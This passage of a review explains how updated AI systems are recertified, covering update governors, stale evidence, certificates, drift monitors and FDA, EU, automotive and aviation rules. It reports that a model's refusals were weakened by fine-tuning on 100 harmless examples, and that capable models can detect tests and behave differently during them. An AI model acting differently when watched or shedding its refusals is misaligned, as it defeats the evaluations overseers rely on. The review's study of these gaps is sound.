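| 3% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 5% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 7% | 167 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

In another set of runs, a fifth of the cases were protected. When the success rate on protected cases was 88%, the overall test adopted the revision in all 100 runs and the combined test in none. At 92%, which met the requirement, the combined test still never adopted the revision, because the simulation ended before the test had enough evidence. At 95%, it adopted the revision every time, after a median of 4,177 protected cases.

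The governor can also get stuck. It allows only one candidate for each version of the rule, so a candidate that never passes prevents any further revision.

### From past results to future ones

The statistical guarantee in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* covers the cases that the governor used for its decision, and not even the first case under the new rule is among them. Two hospitals could have identical records up to the day of the decision and different success rates the next day, so no test of those records can guarantee future success. Applying the guarantee to later cases requires assuming that conditions stay sufficiently stable.

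In a simulation with changing conditions, the success rate in protected cases fell in stages from 99% to 55%. In 27 of 100 runs, the overall test adopted a revision when the current protected rate was below the required 90%. This did not violate the statistical guarantee, which covered only the average over the cases collected for the overall test. The combined test never did this in these runs, but its guarantee has the same limitation.

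### Evidence that goes out of date

A system can go wrong by relying on a correct check after something has changed. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message "passed" stays in the agent's context, the text that the language model receives, so the agent might submit the edited draft because the old one passed.

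After the edit, the message means the same thing and is still true of the old draft, but the agent is no longer justified in relying on it. Alglave and Cousot's semantics therefore records each event with its evidence, sources, time and permission. Before the agent acts, a guard checks that the claim is reliable, the evidence is current, the agent has authority and the proposed action is allowed. The guard checks evidence and authority against the log of events rather than the context, which may omit or summarise events.

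The guard may not be able to observe everything that matters. If it can't detect whether Oma has edited the draft since the check, it has to refuse the submission, because the draft may no longer be ready. Alglave and Cousot prove more generally that a guard can accept exactly the acceptable actions only if its observations separate every acceptable situation from every unacceptable one. To detect edits to Oma's draft, the agent could store the draft's hash with the result of the check and compare it with the current hash before submitting.

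The semantics doesn't establish whether the system's passport rules are correct or what ordinary text means. The application's developers have to supply that information, and an agent with wrong rules can pass every check and still submit an invalid passport application.

### Binding a certificate to a version

A certificate can become outdated in the same way as Oma's check. The simplest protection is to make it lapse whenever anything changes. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a signed certificate tied to a hash of the agent's code, the version of its model and the version of a formal description of its industry's rules. A change to any of the three invalidates the certificate, which also expires after a set time. If regulators change a rule and someone updates the description, the agent has to be recertified even though its software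 is the same.

Tuan and Sanyal present these as design requirements and don't test them. They did test ways of generating the scenarios a certificate would rely on, and the best method covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements. The design calls for at least 95%. A certificate based on these scenarios could therefore be for the right version and still rest on too little evidence.

They also describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a sanctions list. It missed two matches because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. If the bank kept that rule in a separate settings file, editing the rule might not change the code's hash or the model's version, so the certificate would stay valid. The version therefore has to include every setting that affects the property.

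### Tracking what each claim depends on

Invalidating everything after every change is safe but wasteful. The bank shouldn't have to repeat its proof of rule A because it changed the font in its letters. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes recording each safety claim separately, with its measured value, the test conditions, links to the evidence and a hash of the file it describes. The records form a graph in which each claim points to the claims it depends on, so a program can follow the dependencies after an update to find what needs rechecking.

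For the loan model, a proof of rule A depends on the coefficients, the approval threshold and the permitted input ranges. If the model doesn't receive the postcode, a proof of rule B depends only on the list of inputs and how the bank prepares them. Retraining on the same inputs therefore makes the proof of rule A out of date, but not the proof of rule B. A privacy certificate depends on the training code and the number of training runs, so retraining adds to the privacy loss even if the new coefficients equal the old ones.

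Sometimes a claim has to change form when it passes from one component to another. Zhao gives the example of a claim that a dataset contains no personal information. Training adds the risk that the model memorises records, so the claim becomes a measured score for how well the model resists attacks that try to identify its training data.

The rules for combining claims also need justification. Zhao suggests that when two models vote, a conservative robustness score for the pair is the lower of their two scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But that can be too high if each score is the share of inputs on which a model stays correct under attack and a disagreement counts as a failure, because the models might both stay correct on only 40% of inputs. An automated graph would carry this mistake into every claim that depends on the score. A missing link in the graph is also dangerous, because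 a claim that should have been flagged still looks current.

### Monitoring assumptions under drift

Drift can undermine a certificate without any change to the system or its files. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends writing a component's assumptions into an explicit contract. These can include the quality of its sensors, the longest permitted delay, the environment it may operate in and how far its data may shift. Some are easier to monitor than others:

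| Assumption | What the bank needs to check it | When a violation becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debt lie between 0 and 10 | one application | immediately |
| Applicants resemble those in the test sample | many applications | after enough applications arrive |
| People with the same income and debt default as often as before | records of repaid and unpaid loans | months or years later |
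| Next year will resemble this year | next year's data | only afterwards |

Even when the data are available, a monitor can miss slow drift. The detector in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* compares the success rates in the two most recent windows of cases and raises an alarm if the rate has fallen by more than a set margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a fall of 1 point per window would never trigger it, even after a total fall of 20 points. Comparing the current rate with the rate at certification would catch this. An alarm lets the AI model propose a revision but doesn't count as evidence for adopting it.

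A violated assumption doesn't make a certificate false, because the certificate only says what happens if its assumptions hold. How much of it remains useful depends on the property:

- The proof of rule A still holds for every application within the permitted ranges, so the bank only has to send the others to a human.
- A failure rate measured by sampling describes a whole population. Suppose tests showed a rate of at most 0.1%, and 5% of applicants now come from a group that the tests didn't cover. If the other 95% are like the original applicants, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 5.1%, because the model might fail for everyone in the new group.
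- Differential privacy holds for every possible dataset, so changes in the applicants don't affect it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a component report an unknown or degraded status when its assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat its output as reliable. A robot or vehicle can then switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The bank might send applications to its staff or return to an earlier model. Reverting can undo a bad update, but it may not help with drift, because the earlier model was also tested under the old conditions.

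Collecting new test data can restore a statistical certificate, but the new test has to fit within the error budget. If the bank starts a fresh 5% budget each time conditions change, after ten changes it will have used eleven budgets, and its total risk of releasing a bad version could be as high as 55%. Wu and colleagues also point out that dividing time into periods with separate budgets doesn't solve drift, because the data from each period still have to represent the conditions in which the system will run.

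## When do regulators require a changed system to be certified again?

The maker of a medical device or an aircraft usually can't decide alone when a changed system needs another review. A regulator or an accredited body approved a particular version, and the rules determine which changes that approval still covers. The simplest rule would end the approval after any change, as Tuan and Sanyal propose for AI agents. Most regimes instead let makers release some changes themselves and require an outside review for the rest.

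### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with a plan for its future updates, called a predetermined change control plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the maker of an approved device needs no supplemental application for a change that is consistent with the plan. The same rule applies to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That comparison must use the older device as it was before any planned changes. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than an updated version of the last, and the losses could add up over several products.

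FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. This guidance isn't binding. But once the FDA authorises a plan, it becomes part of the device's description, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the maker must then carry out updates exactly as specified. A change that isn't in the plan, or that fails the plan's acceptance criteria, needs a new submission. (Minor software changes that never needed the FDA's permission don't need a plan either.)

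Medical regulators from several countries have agreed on similar principles in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). A plan can cover only changes within the device's original intended use. The manufacturer should set quantitative, statistically sound acceptance criteria in advance, and a new version should still meet any requirements that the change might unintentionally affect. Revising the plan usually requires a new authorisation.

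The FDA therefore decides in advance which kinds of update are acceptable, and the maker decides whether each update qualifies.

### Substantial modifications under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes but a different test for the rest. It applies to high-risk systems, whose purpose affects people's safety or rights. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment that covers accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data governance and human oversight, among other things. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, explain which later changes require a new assessment. The Act calls these substantial modifications, and its test has the form

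$$\text{new purpose} \;\lor\; (\text{unplanned} \,\land\, \text{affects compliance}).$$

If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. An unplanned change that doesn't affect compliance doesn't count either, and the provider is the first to judge whether a change affects compliance.

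Under the Act's original timetable, these duties applied to many high-risk systems from August 2026, the date given in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026). AI in products that need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, had until August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. As of December 2026, the test doesn't yet apply to a medical device that reads X-rays under either timetable.

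### An X-ray model and a new hospital

Suppose a company sells a model that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The company's plan allows retraining on images from new hospitals that use the same types of scanner. After retraining, tests must show with 95% confidence that the model detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs at both the new hospitals and the original ones.

A new hospital joins, and the company retrains the model. On fresh test images, the new version finds 376 of 400 collapsed lungs at the new hospital (94%) and 364 of 400 at the original hospitals (91%). The lower confidence limits are about 92% and 88%, so the model passes at the new hospital and fails at the original ones. The company can't release it under the plan. (If it retrains every month, the repeated tests also need an error budget.)

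IMDRF distinguishes global changes, which go to every copy of a device, from local changes for a particular site. If the plan had allowed local updates with separate criteria for each site, the company could have installed the new version only at the new hospital. The same product might then give different answers about the same X-ray in two places, which could confuse a radiologist who works in both.

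The table shows how the two regimes would treat several variations on this example.

| Retraining | FDA plan | EU AI Act, once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, same scanner types, all criteria met | release without a new submission | no new assessment if the first one covered this retraining |
| The same, but a criterion missed | new submission | new assessment if the change affects compliance |
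| Adults, a scanner type that isn't in the plan | new submission | new assessment if the change affects compliance |
| Children, when the approval covers only adults | new submission | new assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

The regimes differ most when the new hospital has an unfamiliar scanner but the model works just as well with it. The FDA's plan doesn't cover this change, however good the results are. Under the AI Act, the company could argue that the change doesn't affect compliance. The AI Act's test depends more on a change's effect, but it also gives more discretion to the company that measures it.

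### Cars and security products

Many countries apply UN Regulation No. 156 to software updates for vehicles. An authority assesses the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects a system that needed approval, such as the brakes. An update to the music player can usually go out without further approval. If an update changes something covered by the brake approval, the authority must extend that approval or issue a new one. The manufacturer then changes the approved software's identification number so that an inspector can tell which approval applies.

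Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A certificate covers one version of a product. Under the standard's rules on assurance continuity, a developer who changes the product writes an impact analysis report, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. After a minor change, the body can extend the certificate to the new version without another evaluation. After a major change, evaluators examine the product again but can reuse earlier results for parts the change didn't affect. An outside body therefore judges each new version before it is certified, whereas under an FDA plan the maker judges new versions itself.

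Until the certification body accepts a security patch, customers may have to choose between a certified product with a known hole and a safer product without a certificate.

Both regimes also rely on someone being able to trace what a change affects, which is much harder for a retrained network than for a patch to braking software.

### Aircraft and frozen models

Aviation researchers have mostly avoided this difficulty by considering models that don't change after training. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA to inform guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers only static neural networks. It treats a network retrained on data from its use as a new static model that replaces the old one.

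They concentrate on two properties of the model:

- Generalizability means that the model performs as required on inputs that it didn't encounter during development but that belong to its intended operating conditions. Developers estimate this by comparing performance on training data and test data.
- Robustness means that the model keeps its intended behaviour when its inputs vary within set limits.

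Robustness in this sense can require comparing two outputs. A useful classifier can have it, unlike exact global robustness, because Agogino and colleagues exempt inputs at the boundary between two answers.

Aviation regulators accept several kinds of evidence, including test results, proofs of robustness around particular inputs, and measurements of how well the data cover the operating conditions. They also recommend measuring performance again after engineers convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's hardware. The conversion may remove neurons or connections, so it is an update even without retraining. The regulators don't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk.

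In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study sponsored by the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the centre of the runway after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. A failure could be catastrophic, so they assume aviation's strictest assurance level. Their findings aren't FAA policy, but the FAA and NASA are considering the framework they use as an alternative way to certify software that existing standards don't suit.

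The framework requires a product to have three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- Correctness: the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because engineers usually can't match parts of the network to particular requirements. Paul and colleagues ask engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard and to write a requirement to address each one. Some of these requirements apply to other components, such as a requirement that the flight computer signal a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

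This check may miss an error that the three networks share. The network in the study had a mean squared error of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on images taken in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. If all three cameras fed copies of this network, the copies could agree on a wrong position at night, and the flight computer would not report a disagreement.

Each property depends on a list of premises, and each premise needs evidence. Paul and colleagues do not prescribe the type of evidence, but they require the final checks to use data independent of the development data. Engineers check the network after training and again on the aircraft's hardware.

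The method is mainly for assurance at design time and has no rule for deciding which retrained networks keep their approval. After retraining, the premises about training data and test results would probably need to be checked again, while the requirement on the flight computer could stay the same. A sensor update could matter even without retraining, because Paul and colleagues list it as a possible cause of inputs unlike those in the training data.

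### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use against which to check a change. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) explain in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that the European Commission's guidelines for these models instead consider how much computation the change uses. A threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original model helps determine when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties.

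Hacker and Holweg, whom Afdideh and colleagues cite, object that some techniques substantially change a model's behaviour with very little computation. For example, knowledge editing rewrites particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering adjusts its internal states while it runs.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also fall far below the threshold. Guo and colleagues weakened the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on only 100 harmless examples. Meta had trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model of fixed size, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold corresponds to about 5 trillion. Even with 1,000 tokens per example and ten passes through the examples, the fine-tuning would have used one million tokens, or about one five-millionth of the threshold.

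AI developers have also set their own triggers for evaluating changed models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computation. It also required one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. This second trigger could catch a series of small changes, but possibly months after the first one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covered changes in how people could use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes meant earlier safety reports no longer applied.

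These policies mainly covered new dangerous capabilities, so a fine-tuned model that merely refused less often might not have triggered them. The company also decides for itself whether it has reached a trigger, and it can rewrite the policy. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn more generally that companies can scale back internal safeguards when their priorities change, and that outsiders may hardly notice.

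### Scores, comparisons and processes

The acceptance criteria in an FDA plan are usually thresholds on test data, so they support only a statistical claim about patients like those in the sample. A maker could add a relational criterion, for example that rotating an X-ray by two degrees must not change the answer. For a small enough model, the maker could also require retraining to keep the weights within a certified region. IMDRF's principles don't require either of these measures.

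In another sense, the FDA approves a procedure. The plan describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model and test it, and any model produced this way that passes the tests is acceptable. This guarantee is weaker than the one in differential privacy, where a proof covers every model the training algorithm can produce. Nobody has shown that the X-ray company's retraining always produces a safe model, so patients depend on the tests to catch unsafe ones.

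The other regimes combine these elements in different proportions. The AI Act sets requirements for a system's accuracy and robustness and for the provider's documentation, data management and monitoring. UN Regulation No. 156 mostly covers the manufacturer's process, while other regulations set the technical standards for brakes and steering. Common Criteria evaluators examine a product's security functions and how its developers work. A sound process makes a good update more likely but does not guarantee one.

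### Should certification ever be finished?

Some researchers think this approach relies too heavily on assessment before release. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that even a flawless evaluation describes a system at a single moment, after which its inputs change and people use it in unexpected ways. They add that the most capable models can increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them. They want independent certification based on a system's effects in use, and point to aviation, where incidents must be reported.

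*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that certifiers keep revising the list of uses and contexts in which a system may operate. In its example, a delivery drone that loses its wireless connection must land wherever it is, and might land on a delivery robot. Connections fail more often among concrete buildings, so a certifier might at first allow the drone only in suburbs. Designers could then make it land on designated roofs in the city, and the certifier could allow it there after further tests. Testing moves from the laboratory to closely supervised use, then to ordinary use with monitoring, and can go back a stage when something unexpected happens.

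The case against frequent recertification is that it delays improvements. IMDRF notes that traditional reviews can hold up important updates to medical software. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that stopping updates isn't safe either, because a model gradually stops fitting the conditions in which it works. If a hospital's new scanners cause the X-ray model to miss collapsed lungs, a longer review of the updated model keeps the worse one in use for longer.

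Plans approved in advance seem a sensible compromise, but few companies use them. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found most makers of such devices weren't using the plans, and called this a missed opportunity. The extra work may be part of the reason, since IMDRF acknowledges that plans make the first submission more complex and that countries treat them differently. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found FDA submissions lacked technical details reviewers would need to judge a model's reliability and changes. The US military has a related problem, as its main process for buying software gives weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, according to Lugo and Davis (2026) in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

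### An envelope of tolerated changes

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a way to handle updates that are small enough to keep their approval but large enough to matter to users. The provider defines an envelope of acceptable changes and measures several aspects of the system after each update, such as its accuracy and robustness. Leaving the envelope triggers a new assessment, a return to the old version or another corrective step. Within the envelope, the provider has to inform users if

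$$\Delta\big(m(t_0),\, m(t_i)\big) > \epsilon,$$

where $m(t_0)$ and $m(t_i)$ are the measurements at deployment and after update $i$, $\Delta$ is the distance between them, and $\epsilon$ is the threshold for disclosure. The comparison is always with the original version, so it can also catch bio-creep, the gradual decline that results from many small losses.

Their example is a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. After an upgrade to the hospitals' CT scanners, the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly, so the system keeps its approval. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often. Doctors who have learned when to trust the system may now misjudge it. Under the proposal, the screen would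 show them a short notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ.

The notice also affects who is responsible if something goes wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine that, four days after such an update, a patient who should have been transferred wasn't, because the doctor didn't know the system had changed. The provider can show that the system stayed within its envelope, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived. A disclosure rule would have required the provider to warn the hospital or take responsibility for a documented decision that the change was too small to mention.

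Whether the provider sends a warning depends on what it measures. Suppose overall accuracy rises from 91% to 92%, but the old and new versions give different advice for 15% of patients over 75. A provider that tracks only overall accuracy would see a change of 1 percentage point and send no warning. To find the differences, it has to run both versions on the same patients and compare the advice.
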